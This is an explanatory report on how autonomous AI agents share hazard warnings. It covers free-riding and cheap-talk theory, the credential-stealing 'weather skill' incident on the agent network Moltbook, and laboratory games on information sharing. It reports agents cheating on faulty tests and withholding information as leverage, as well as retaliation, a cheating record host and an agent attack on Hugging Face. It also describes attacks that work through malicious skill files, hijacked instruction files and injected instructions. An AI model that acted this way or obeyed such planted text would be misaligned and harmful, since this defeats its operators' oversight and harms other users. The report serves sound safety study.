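# How autonomous AI agents could share warnings and other information, and what makes them report honestly

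## What agents could tell one another, and why they might not

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and bears the consequences of what it does. Agents that work for different operators visit the same web pages and install the same software, so they meet the same hazards and could warn one another.

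Suppose an agent is about to install a tool for converting spreadsheets. It reads the code first and finds that the tool copies the user's saved passwords to an unknown server. It does not install the tool, so its own operator is safe. Thousands of other agents are about to install the same tool, and most of them will not read the code. One message could protect them, much as in a real case on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But sending it costs the agent's operator a little money and brings that operator nothing, and a reader cannot immediately tell whether the warning is true or whether its author sells a competing converter.

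### Warnings, general data and scarce resources

The password warning is just as useful to the agent that discovered it after a thousand others have read it. The same is true of most general information about the agents' surroundings, such as which tool fails on which files, what a service charges, or what the weather is like. Exchanges for this kind of knowledge already exist. Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's AI company, runs *cq exchange*, where agents store and look up what they have learned from experience, either in private areas or in a public commons. InfoQ (2026) reported that Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, has launched a similar service for agents.

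Agents may, however, have reason to withhold information about scarce resources. If an agent finds a flight with two cheap seats left, every agent it tells is a rival for them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) treats such cases as part of a general problem of information asymmetry, in which interacting agents know different things that bear on a joint action. It argues that information is a strategic asset, so a selfish agent has a reason to guard it. It adds that greater capability will not remove the problem by default, because the problem comes from the agents' interests. Agents that can send and process messages more easily may still prefer not to share what they know.

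### Four stages at which a report can fail

A hazard report helps only if someone discovers the hazard, someone sends the report, and the receiver checks it and then uses it.

Reading a tool's code to check for harm uses computing time, and most tools are harmless, so an agent that expects others to check has a reason not to. Economists call this moral hazard: an actor puts in too little effort because others receive most of the benefit and cannot see how much effort it made. If an agent reports nothing, other agents cannot tell whether it inspected the tool and found no problem or never inspected it.

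Agents can fail to share information even when none of them has a motive to hide it. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave groups of agents problems in which the decisive facts were split among the members. In one, four agents choose between three places of refuge. All of them know that a bridge leads to one of the places. Only one agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The agents could use a fact once someone had stated it, but they failed to consider that others might hold facts they hadn't yet shared. At least one of the newest models does better. In a similar test in Anthropic's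 *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups running the company's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running its other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time.

An agent that reports another may also face retaliation, which can be a much greater burden than writing the report. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) ran a simulated town in which agents could steal, punch and intimidate, and could report one another for it. Offenders went on to commit crimes against the agents that had reported them, with counts of 28 and 33 in one study and 15 and 17 in the next. One agent, instructed to create conflict, committed most of the crimes in both studies, so the counts show that retaliation can happen but not how often ordinary agents would retaliate.

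An agent that checks a report has to decide whether to believe it. In another of Anthropic's tests, a listening agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts that partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable. A careful listener could work out who was lying because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, whereas the company's Sonnet models fell to 62%.

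A true and credible report can still go unused. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) describes a research collective of AI agents in which some agents complained of fraudulent proofs, but the fraud continued. Nobody monitored the complaint channel during the run, and the agents had no tool for removing a fraudulent submission.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured the effect of warnings by giving teams of agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, which was forbidden. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat, naming the faulty test and the rule, reduced that to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But when the team's shared record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning,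 compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The placement of a warning also mattered. When an honest agent put a note in the record, above its own code, copying barely changed, at 78 of 84 agents compared with 81 of 84 without the note.

### The arithmetic of free-riding

Suppose that sending a warning leaves the sender 1 unit worse off and each of nine other agents 2 units better off. The group gains 18 − 1 = 17 units, but a sender that acts only in its own interest won't send the warning.

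Now let each of the ten agents find one such hazard in every round. The table gives one agent's result for a round.

| The agent | If the other nine warn | If the other nine stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| warns | 17 | −1 |
| stays silent | 18 | 0 |

In both columns, an agent earns 1 more by staying silent, yet ten silent agents earn nothing and ten agents that warn earn 17 each. This is free-riding, which means using others' reports without the burden of producing one's own. If several agents see the same hazard, each may also wait for another to report it, which is called the volunteer's dilemma.

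Warning can become the better choice when the agents face the same decision repeatedly. Suppose all ten agents warn each round until one keeps silent, and then all stop for good. If d is the chance that another round follows, an agent that always warns expects 17/(1 − d) in total, while one that keeps silent gets 18 now and nothing later. Warning is better whenever d is above 1/18, or about 6%. But this assumes that the others notice the silence, and a warning that was never sent leaves no trace. If silence is discovered only with probability q, the threat of stopping deters it only when q × 17d/(1 − d) is greater than 1. With an even chance of another round, q has to exceed only 1/17, but it may be zero for an agent that was the only one to read the code.

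If agents have reputations, the group doesn't have to punish everyone when one member stays silent. Members check who has sent useful reports and favour those agents, for example by warning them earlier or giving them more business. If sending a warning sets the sender back by 1 and the favour is worth 1.5, the sender ends up 0.5 ahead. This requires each agent to keep a lasting name, with a record of its reports that others consult.

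Payment is the most direct remedy. If each of the nine receivers pays the sender 0.2, the sender collects 1.8 and ends up 0.8 ahead, each receiver ends up 1.8 ahead, and the total gain is still 17. But someone has to collect the money from agents that would rather read the warning for free. An agent could also earn the 1.8 by inventing a hazard in a tool it never opened. Payment therefore requires a way to check that reports are true, or a substitute such as peer prediction, which pays for a report according to how well it predicts another observer's report.

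Experiments with games have tested how far AI agents follow this arithmetic. In a public-goods game, players choose how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone, and people typically give less as the rounds go by. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested language models in this game. Of the eleven with complete results, seven gave more at the end than at the start, three gave the same and one gave less. This is encouraging for the hope that agents will warn others without reward. But repetition supports cooperation less reliably than the theory suggests. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see in games of this general kind. In one game, without written reasoning, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% when it could see eighty,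 while Google's Gemma-3-12B stayed at 100%. The players in these games also had no operator with a budget, and an operator that sees what its agent spends on other people's safety can tell it to stop.

### When words cost nothing

Every warning described so far has been true. A false warning usually takes less work to produce, because its author doesn't have to inspect anything. Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" when sending them takes no effort or resources and nobody can check them. Receivers have reason to believe such messages only if the sender's interests make them credible.

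Suppose one in ten spreadsheet converters steals passwords. An agent, the receiver, gains 1 by installing a safe converter, loses 4 by installing one that steals passwords, and gets 0 by installing nothing. If it installs a converter without knowing which kind it is, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. Another agent, the sender, knows whether the converter is safe and can send one of two messages, "safe" or "steals passwords". Sending either message does not itself reduce the sender's payoff.

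If the sender gains when the receiver gains, it tells the truth, the receiver believes it, and the receiver's expected gain rises to 0.9. A competitor that gains whatever the receiver loses would lie to a trusting receiver about whether the tool is safe or a thief. The receiver's expected gain would then be −0.4, which is worse than the 0.5 it gets by installing blindly. If the receiver learned to believe the opposite of every message, the competitor would switch to telling the truth. The only stable outcome is that the receiver ignores the message and installs blindly. The tool maker's messages are no more useful, because it wants an installation in every case and will always write "safe".

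Wolitzky's MIT lecture *Cheap Talk* (2024) sets out the general results behind these cases. When the sender and receiver have common interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, but when their interests are directly opposed, messages are worthless. Every such game also has an equilibrium in which receivers ignore all messages and senders therefore have no reason to choose them with care. Even agents with common interests may therefore ignore one another's messages.

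Most senders share some, but not all, of the receiver's interests. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that such a sender will report only a range in which the truth lies, and that communication can carry more information the closer the two sets of interests are. A numerical example from Wolitzky can be applied to warnings. Suppose a tool's danger is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The receiver wants its caution to match the danger, and the sender wants it 3/16 higher. If the receiver took every report at face value, a sender that saw a danger of 0 would report 1/4, because caution would then miss the sender's ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. The receiver therefore can't rely on exact reports. A cruder vocabulary, with one word for the two lower levels and another for the two higher, can still work if 1/4 is common compared with 0 and 3/4 is common compared with 1/2,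 because falsely using the higher word would then raise caution too far above what the sender wants.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable information as two extremes, with real situations falling between them. When receivers can verify information, an agent can withhold it but cannot lie about it. The password warning is close to verifiable if the sender attaches the offending lines of code. "This website gave me false prices yesterday" is closer to cheap talk, because the page may have changed. When information is verifiable, silence can also be revealing. Hammond and colleagues cite the argument that rational agents will disclose what they know because others would otherwise suspect the worst. The argument is weaker for hazards, because a silent agent may never have looked for them.

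### What makes an expectation a norm

A sharing norm is a group's shared expectation about what its members should report, to whom and how truthfully, with some disapproval or penalty for breaking it. The members enforce it themselves by thinking less of an agent or operator that knew about a threat and kept quiet, and perhaps by no longer sharing information with it. A law can also require reporting, but a public authority enforces it with fines or courts. A technical protocol fixes the form of a message, such as which field holds a tool's digital fingerprint. Computers reject messages in the wrong form, but the protocol doesn't oblige anyone to send one.

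The scope for norms depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can order its agents to report, but nobody can give that order on the open internet, so reporting there depends much more on what the agents expect of one another.

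Norms can also form around the wrong conduct. Agents in Vaid's experiment could see in the record what their teammates did and what the system approved, and he thinks this influenced them more than an explicit rule against cheating. This reading is supported by the fact that agents copied the identical cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted. He also acknowledges that agents may simply have learned from the record a method that worked, and 59 of 172 agents did cheat after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected. Either way, this is a norm only in a weak sense, because agents followed what others did but nobody in the experiment penalised an agent for being honest.

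### How AI agents differ from people as reporters

Many agents are copies of one model, and copies tend to notice and overlook the same things. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave a new branch of their code exactly the same name. Mozilla.ai argues in *cq* that knowledge confirmed by several agents across several codebases deserves more weight than one model's best guess, but this holds only to the extent that the agents err independently. A trick in the code that fools one copy may fool the others too, so confirmation from ten copies may be worth little more than confirmation from one.

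Copies of an agent may also all fail to send a warning. In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson (2026) notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the attack. He adds that the agents that found the group's hidden message board were probably already cheating, which makes them a poor sample of agents in general.

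Similarity between agents can also encourage warnings. If ten copies of an agent are certain to make the same choice, each gets 17 in the free-riding table if they all warn and 0 if none do, so warning is better. Hammond and colleagues trace this reasoning to work on the prisoner's dilemma between near-identical players. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested it by telling models what percentage of their decision-making the other agent shared, and found that this can lead them to cooperate. The wording had to be precise because models had interpreted "similar" in earlier versions in at least three incompatible ways.

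Agent identities are easy to create and replace. A person who lies to colleagues has to face them afterwards, but an operator can delete a lying agent and start another under a new name. An operator can also start a thousand agents that all vouch for the same false report. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent ones. Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose. Hammond and colleagues propose unique identifiers for agents, which a reputation system could use. To stop Sybil attacks, such identifiers would have to be hard to obtain in bulk.

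An operator may instruct a willing agent not to report, perhaps because a warning would reveal that the operator's own passwords have leaked or would save its competitors. Whoever runs the exchange also has interests. In a further study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, three organisations shared the simulated town and one of them hosted its records. When the host cheated, it upheld none of the 42 complaints against its own agents and all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. The other agents kept filing complaints. Two of the three researchers designed the decentralised record system that the study recommends instead, although they registered the study's design in advance and published every run.

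A message can also be used to attack the agent that reads it. Language models do not reliably separate information from commands, so a text that begins as a warning about a password thief can end with an instruction to run a "cleaning" program that steals passwords. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, points out that agents often talk in free-form language instead of through rigid interfaces, which makes them adaptable but also exposes them to such attacks. Hammond and colleagues describe text-only attacks in which each compromised agent forwards the malicious instructions to others, and a simulation in which a single doctored image could spread through as many as a million agents. Just reading a warning can harm an agent, though it rarely harms a person, so a cautious operator may decide that the agent should read no warnings from strangers.

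Agents can pass on a warning within seconds, before many others have installed the tool, but a false warning can spread just as fast and ruin an honest toolmaker. Messages also lose information as they are relayed. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now an old model, rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then tested how many factual questions it could still answer from the result. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. An agent that forwards the original report with the code attached avoids that loss and lets the next reader check the report.

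## Warnings on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Moltbook is a social network meant only for AI agents, which opened on 28 January 2026. Like the forum site Reddit, it has communities for different topics, comments under each post, and votes up or down. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, free software that gives a language model access to its owner's files, command line and internet connection.

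OpenClaw agents take on new tasks through "skills", small packages built around a text file of instructions. Owners find most of them on a public marketplace called ClawHub. Once an owner installs the Moltbook skill, the agent adds Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent to work through a checklist. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that at each interval the agent fetches a file called heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and carries out its steps, such as reading the feed, commenting on a post or writing one. The interval was about four hours at first and thirty minutes from 5 February.

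Whoever controls that file can direct every agent that fetches it. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) points out that Moltbook's operator could have hijacked all 1.5 million of the site's users by putting malicious instructions in the file.

### The weather skill that stole passwords

On 30 January an account called eudaemon_0 posted a warning titled "The supply chain attack nobody is talking about: skill.md is an unsigned binary". An unsigned binary is a program that carries no proof of who made it. A skill file is written in plain English, but an agent follows its instructions much as a computer runs a program, and nobody had verified who wrote it.

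*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the post. According to the post, someone called Rufio had scanned all 286 skills then on the marketplace with YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns typical of malicious software, and found one that posed as a weather tool. This skill read the file in which the agent's software keeps its passwords and access keys, and sent the contents to webhook.site, a public service that records whatever data it receives. Anyone with the skill's code could check these details.

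The post also proposed four changes. Authors would sign their skills, and each skill would declare what it needs access to. Each skill would also carry a record of who wrote it, audited it and vouches for it, an idea the post took from Islamic scholarship, where scholars judge a saying by the chain of people who passed it on. Agents would run scans themselves and publish the results, which would have made Moltbook an exchange for hazard reports.

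*Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library* (Specter, 2026) called the post the most-discussed thread of the week. Live in the Future's *335 Poisoned Skills, 300,000 Exposed Agents* reports that it had 7,909 upvotes, the highest score on the platform. That is plausible, since the highest score in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data was 7,858. But upvotes on Moltbook were easy to fake. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blog post about the site's first weekend, describes an account that collected 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents on the site.

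### Who was behind the warning

Specter calls Rufio an "agent security researcher", which could mean an agent that does security research or a person who studies agents. More is known about eudaemon_0, the account that spread the news. According to Astral Codex Ten, the account promoted a messaging app for agents that its owner had built, and the blog's writer suspects some direct human control. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, who said that some widely shared posts came from bots whose owners were marketing their own messaging apps, a description that fits eudaemon_0. Promoting an app doesn't make the warning false, but it suggests that the account could gain attention from it.

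Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell agents from people by the timing of their posts. An agent on a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, and a person who prompts it in between makes the intervals irregular. Li took the gaps between each account's posts and divided their standard deviation by their average. An account that posts every four hours, give or take one, scores about 0.25. Li read scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% scored below 0.5, 36.8% scored above 1 and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral themes, which included an invented lobster religion but not the warning, and none began with a clearly autonomous account.

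However, irregular timing is weak evidence that a person is posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular gaps between posts in 99 of the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of their study. The typical gap was under four minutes, which they took as a sign of automated scripts. A person may have started such a script but was not typing each post.

Moltbook's security failures make it unclear who wrote the warning. Li recounts that the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected, and that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let a person post as any agent. So eudaemon_0 may have written the warning alone, with its owner's help, or not at all.

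### Whether any agent acted on it

None of these accounts records an agent that removed or refused the weather skill because of the post, but malicious skills did attract discussion. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) sorted 4,943 posts by topic, all with more than 50 comments. The third-largest group was 113 posts about malicious skills and whether to trust code, which averaged 1,540 comments each. 10a Labs did not try to measure whether anything agents read on Moltbook changed what they did elsewhere.

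Agents' own statements would not be conclusive evidence either. Astral Codex Ten quotes an agent that thanked another for a useful working method and said it "used to spend weeks" debating how to design software. No agent of the time could work on one problem for weeks, so the agent had made this up. An agent that said it had deleted a dangerous skill might also be making that up.

OpenClaw's design also gives reason to doubt that the warning had much effect. Dube and colleagues inspected the software and concluded that what an agent writes depends mostly on the text it is given at that moment, including its identity file, its instructions, its stored notes and the posts it has just fetched. Individual agents had no lasting memory of their social exchanges. An agent could therefore read the warning, write an approving comment, and later install the weather skill, unless it had saved a note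 that it would reread before installing anything.

### How many malicious skills there were

The warning described one bad skill, but when Koi, a security firm, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, it found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that Koi later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites another security team, Antiy CERT, which had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February. One account had published 677 of them.

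Rufio's scan found a problem in 0.35% of skills, and Koi's in 12%. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the marketplace was growing fast and attackers may have uploaded most of their skills after Rufio's scan. The method probably mattered too. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) and the company's post three days earlier analyse several malicious skills in detail. One claimed to provide financial data and contained almost no code, and no antivirus program flagged it. Its instructions were to download and run another program, which stole passwords. A search for suspicious patterns in code can easily miss a skill like that. The warning was true, but a reader who took "one out of 286" as a measure of the danger would have trusted the other 285 far too much.

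VirusTotal's post of 5 February also describes a skill called "rankaj", which fetched real weather data while sending the file of access keys to webhook.site. This may be the skill in the warning, since the details match closely. However, VirusTotal does not mention the warning, and it also found a second malicious weather skill that worked differently.

According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Koi began its audit in late January and published on 1 February, two days after the warning on Moltbook. These dates don't support the claim in Live in the Future that agents on Moltbook noticed the problem two weeks before the security firms. Koi's audit may also have been partly an agent's work, because according to the title of its report, a bot of the kind under attack found the skills. The important difference is that a member of Koi's staff validated every finding before publication. A security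 firm has a commercial reason to pay for such checking, but a single agent's owner usually doesn't.

Attackers spent almost nothing to publish a skill, because they needed only one text file and an account more than a week old. They also inflated download counts and ratings so that malicious skills appeared above honest ones. An agent that treated popularity as a sign of safety would have chosen a malicious skill.

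### Evidence that agents caution one another

One famous post is weak evidence of how agents usually behave. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents to find out how often agents tell one another to do things and whether other agents object when the advice looks risky.

They scored each post by the share of its words that often appear in instructions, such as "run", "use", "do", "should", "must" and "how to". Any post that scored above zero counted as "action-inducing", so a single "should" in 500 words was enough. By this measure, 7,173 posts, or 18.4%, were action-inducing. Comments with words such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this" counted as norm enforcement, and those with "good idea" or "this works" counted as endorsement.

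Most comments were neither endorsing nor cautionary, and endorsement was more common than caution overall. But action-inducing posts drew a larger share of cautionary comments and a slightly smaller share of endorsing ones than other posts did. Manik and Wang call this "selective social regulation" and interpret it as the beginnings of norms among agents. They describe the difference as significant, but their results section shows it only in a chart, without percentages or a statistical test.

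The eudaemon_0 post shows the problem with counting words. It proposes that agents "run" scans, so the method would count it as action-inducing. If another agent agreed by replying, "Thanks, that skill is unsafe," the method would record the reply as a rebuke. Posts about security are likely to contain instructions and attract replies about risk, so they could produce some of the reported pattern even if no agent objected to another's advice.

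Manik and Wang's sample also contains few comments, about one for every seven posts. Dube and colleagues, who collected full comment threads from the 100 largest communities, had nearly eight per post. Even a perfect classification of the comments could not show that behaviour changed, and Manik and Wang acknowledge that they had no record of whether any agent carried out an instruction. To find out whether a caution works, a researcher would need to know what agents installed or ran, and compare those that had seen the caution with similar agents that had not.

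### Evidence that few agents paid attention

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied a much larger sample, 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March, and reached a much bleaker conclusion. In 91.4% of threads that received any comment, the post's author never commented. An author that doesn't return cannot say which version of a skill is affected, or withdraw a warning that turns out to be wrong.

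Votes gave readers little help in deciding what to believe. Of all comments, 97.3% received no upvote, so a reply from an agent that had checked a claim would rarely stand out. Downvotes were rare, with 1,084 on all 6.7 million comments. Posts received 19,340 downvotes and 3.2 million upvotes. Downvotes hardly penalized even the ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content, which together received 218 downvotes and 80,291 upvotes.

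When one agent had commented on another's post, the second had commented on one of the first agent's posts in only 3.3% of cases. The researchers cite reciprocity rates between 22% and 60% for human platforms. With so few repeated dealings, agents could hardly deter free-riding by withdrawing their help.

These averages probably make the agents look worse than they were. About two fifths of all posts were automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens, and their authors had no reason to come back and talk. The researchers also missed some conversation, because Moltbook's interface returned only some of the deeper replies and they collected complete threads for just 7,243 heavily discussed posts. Figures for security threads alone would be a fairer test of whether agents take warnings seriously.

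### Advice and checklist steps

Moltbook's instruction files advised agents to upvote helpful posts, correct wrong ones and welcome newcomers. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents ignored this advice because it was not a step in the heartbeat checklist. To test this, they compared 41 archived copies of the files, found six changes, and looked at activity before and after each.

A firm limit that took effect on 8 February allowed a new agent only 3 posts and 20 comments in its first 24 hours, and it cut the average number of actions on an agent's first day from 32.9 to 4.0. Such a limit works even if the agent never reads it, as long as the server refuses the extra messages.

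Moltbook rewrote the heartbeat file around 1 March, which provided the closest test of advice against checklist steps. The table lists three of the new instructions alongside what the researchers measured, though they had only four days of data after the change.

| New instruction in the checklist | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't post just because time has passed | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |
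| Upvote every post or comment you enjoy | Comments with an upvote | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Upvote every post or comment you enjoy | Posts with an upvote | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| Reply first to activity on your own posts | Threads in which the author took part | 13.1% | 12.7% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents follow soft guidance once it becomes an explicit step. The fall in posting fits this, though Moltbook changed the whole file at once and other causes may have contributed. The other results fit poorly. The reported 10.7% rise in comment upvotes is only 0.4 percentage points, and upvoting of posts fell. Agents also replied in their own threads slightly less than before, even though this was now the first priority on the list. There is good evidence that agents neglected advice outside the checklist, but still only weak evidence that moving it into the checklist solves the problem.

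This suggests that a norm about warnings will do little if it is only a sentence in a file. "Tell others about dangerous skills" would probably have had as little effect as the advice to correct wrong posts. An instruction such as "before you install a skill, search for warnings about it" is more likely to work if it is in the checklist the agent follows when installing skills, because the agent then reads it when deciding whether to install one.

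But agents that follow a checklist step are obeying whoever wrote the checklist, not a norm they formed among themselves. Following it also requires the trust that eudaemon_0 warned about. Moltbook's heartbeat file included an instruction for agents to download the newest version of Moltbook's own skill and overwrite the old one. An agent that accepts safety instructions this way will also accept harmful ones.

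### Weighing the two studies, and Moltbook since

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An agent can write a cautionary comment, as Manik and Wang observed, and then never return to the thread, and the comment may get no votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues' findings matter more for whether Moltbook had a sharing norm, because agents that rarely returned to threads or downvoted had little means of enforcing one. The post about the weather skill shows that a true and checkable warning can reach a large audience of agents within days. But it was a single post by one of the site's best-known accounts. A warning from an unknown agent would have been much less likely to reach that audience, since 59.6% of posts received no comments.

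The number of agents active each day on Moltbook peaked at 33,790 on 11 February and then declined. Of the 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had been inactive for at least two days when the study ended on 9 March. On 25 February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a mathematical puzzle before a new post became visible, and loosened its advice on which accounts to follow. In the week after, posts per day rose from about 12,000 to 32,000, and the share flagged as spam nearly doubled, to 15.6%. Meta, the owner of Facebook, nevertheless took an interest in the site.

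Some of what the warning asked for now exists on ClawHub, the skill marketplace, but companies' scanners do much of the checking that eudaemon_0 wanted agents to do. *ClawHub Security Signals* compares three ways of scanning ClawHub's skills, including VirusTotal's, and finds that they disagree about which skills are dangerous.

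## An experiment in which sharing costs nothing

Moltbook's records don't show why an agent kept quiet, because nobody knows what it knew. In a laboratory game, researchers know which agent holds each fact and who has asked for it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built such a game in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. In the earlier free-riding example, sending a warning left the sender 1 unit worse off. In this game, sending a message doesn't change the sender's payoff, so a selfish agent has no reason to send or withhold it.

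### How the game works

Ten agents, all copies of one language model, play 20 rounds as workers at a fictional company. The game has 100 pieces of information, such as the sales figure for one quarter, and each agent starts with its own share of them. An agent always has two tasks, each of which needs four specific pieces. Once it holds all four, it can submit the task to earn $10,000 and get a new task. A public directory lists which agents hold which pieces. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit tasks as often as it likes. Messages are free, and a sender keeps a copy of whatever it sends.

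An agent's revenue depends only on the tasks it submits. Sending a piece helps the receiver, and the sender's revenue is the same whether it sends the piece or refuses. The agents don't compete for tasks or for a prize, so an agent earns nothing by holding another back. The researchers told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others, which means answering every request it can.

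The upper limit on performance comes from a simple program that requests every piece it lacks, answers every request and submits at once. It requests pieces in one round, receives them as the other agents take their turns, and submits in the next round. Each task therefore takes two rounds, which leaves time for ten tasks in each of an agent's two slots, or 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks for ten agents. The program averaged 204 because copies of pieces spread during the game, so agents later need fewer from others.

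### Separating unwillingness from inability

A group may fall short of the ceiling because its agents refuse to share, or because they ask the wrong agents or forget to submit finished work. To separate refusals from mistakes, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time.

In one version, software requested every missing piece from every agent listed as holding it, so the agents only had to answer and submit their tasks. If they were willing to share, output should have come close to the maximum. In the other version, the agents wrote their own requests and software answered each one truthfully. Unwillingness to share could not lower output in this version, so low output would mean that the agents requested or submitted badly.

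The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling for all eight models, which date from 2025.

| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
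| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

OpenAI's o3 completed a third as many tasks as o3-mini, its less capable relative. It reached 94.9% when software answered its requests, so it could request pieces and submit tasks, but only 15.2% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3's agents were failing to cooperate. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents, by contrast, shared readily but did badly even when every request got an answer.

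Across the eight models, output had almost no correlation (r = 0.16) with general ability, measured by users' votes on the Chatbot Arena site. Eight models are too few to rule out a substantial relationship in either direction, but the results do show that a capable model can share very badly.

It is less certain that o3-mini's agents were simply unwilling to share. If they had been, they should have withheld information in the ordinary game too, but there they answered 94.6% of requests and reached half the ceiling. Automating the requests gave them less to do, yet their output fell by two thirds. They also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they held all four pieces, compared with 95% before. Something about the automated version seems to have disrupted their work, perhaps the number of requests or the way the software worded them.

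With requests automated, o3's agents submitted 31 tasks on average, which was 43% of those that were ready, so about 73 must have been ready. Because 73 is still far below 204, slow or missing replies account for most of the shortfall. But the agents also failed to submit more than half of the tasks that were ready, so the automated version does not measure only their willingness to share.

Even agents that remember to ask and submit can fail to inform each other if they send only their conclusions. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If each sends only its own estimate that the order is correct, both truthfully report 50% and neither learns anything. If they send the connector types instead, they can tell whether the order is correct. Agents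 that exchanged ratings such as "probably safe" instead of the code they had seen could fail in the same way.

Receivers can fail as well. In Chu and Shen's tests, a model that received a complete table of 1,024 entries looked up the right answer in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it had more room to reason. *Silo-Bench* (2026) reports a similar problem from 1,620 experiments, in which agents actively exchanged information but failed to combine it. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents that split a pair of tasks succeeded about 30% less often than one agent that did both. The paired agents' messages were often vague or late, and they broke commitments to each other.

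### What the agents wrote

Before acting, each agent wrote a private note about its plans. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, bargaining with it or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents wrote instead about answering requests first to build goodwill.

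Yadav and colleagues read this as evidence that the weak groups withheld information deliberately. They acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may justify a choice it has already made. The search also counted every use of the word "leverage", which can simply mean "use", as in "leverage the directory". Still, the quoted notes leave little doubt that some o3 agents thought they were negotiating.

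o3-mini, by contrast, looks more confused than unwilling. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such phrases, and its runs averaged just 27 completed tasks, so good performance cannot explain why the phrases were missing. It also answered at a high rate in the ordinary game.

### Instructions, bonuses and hidden progress

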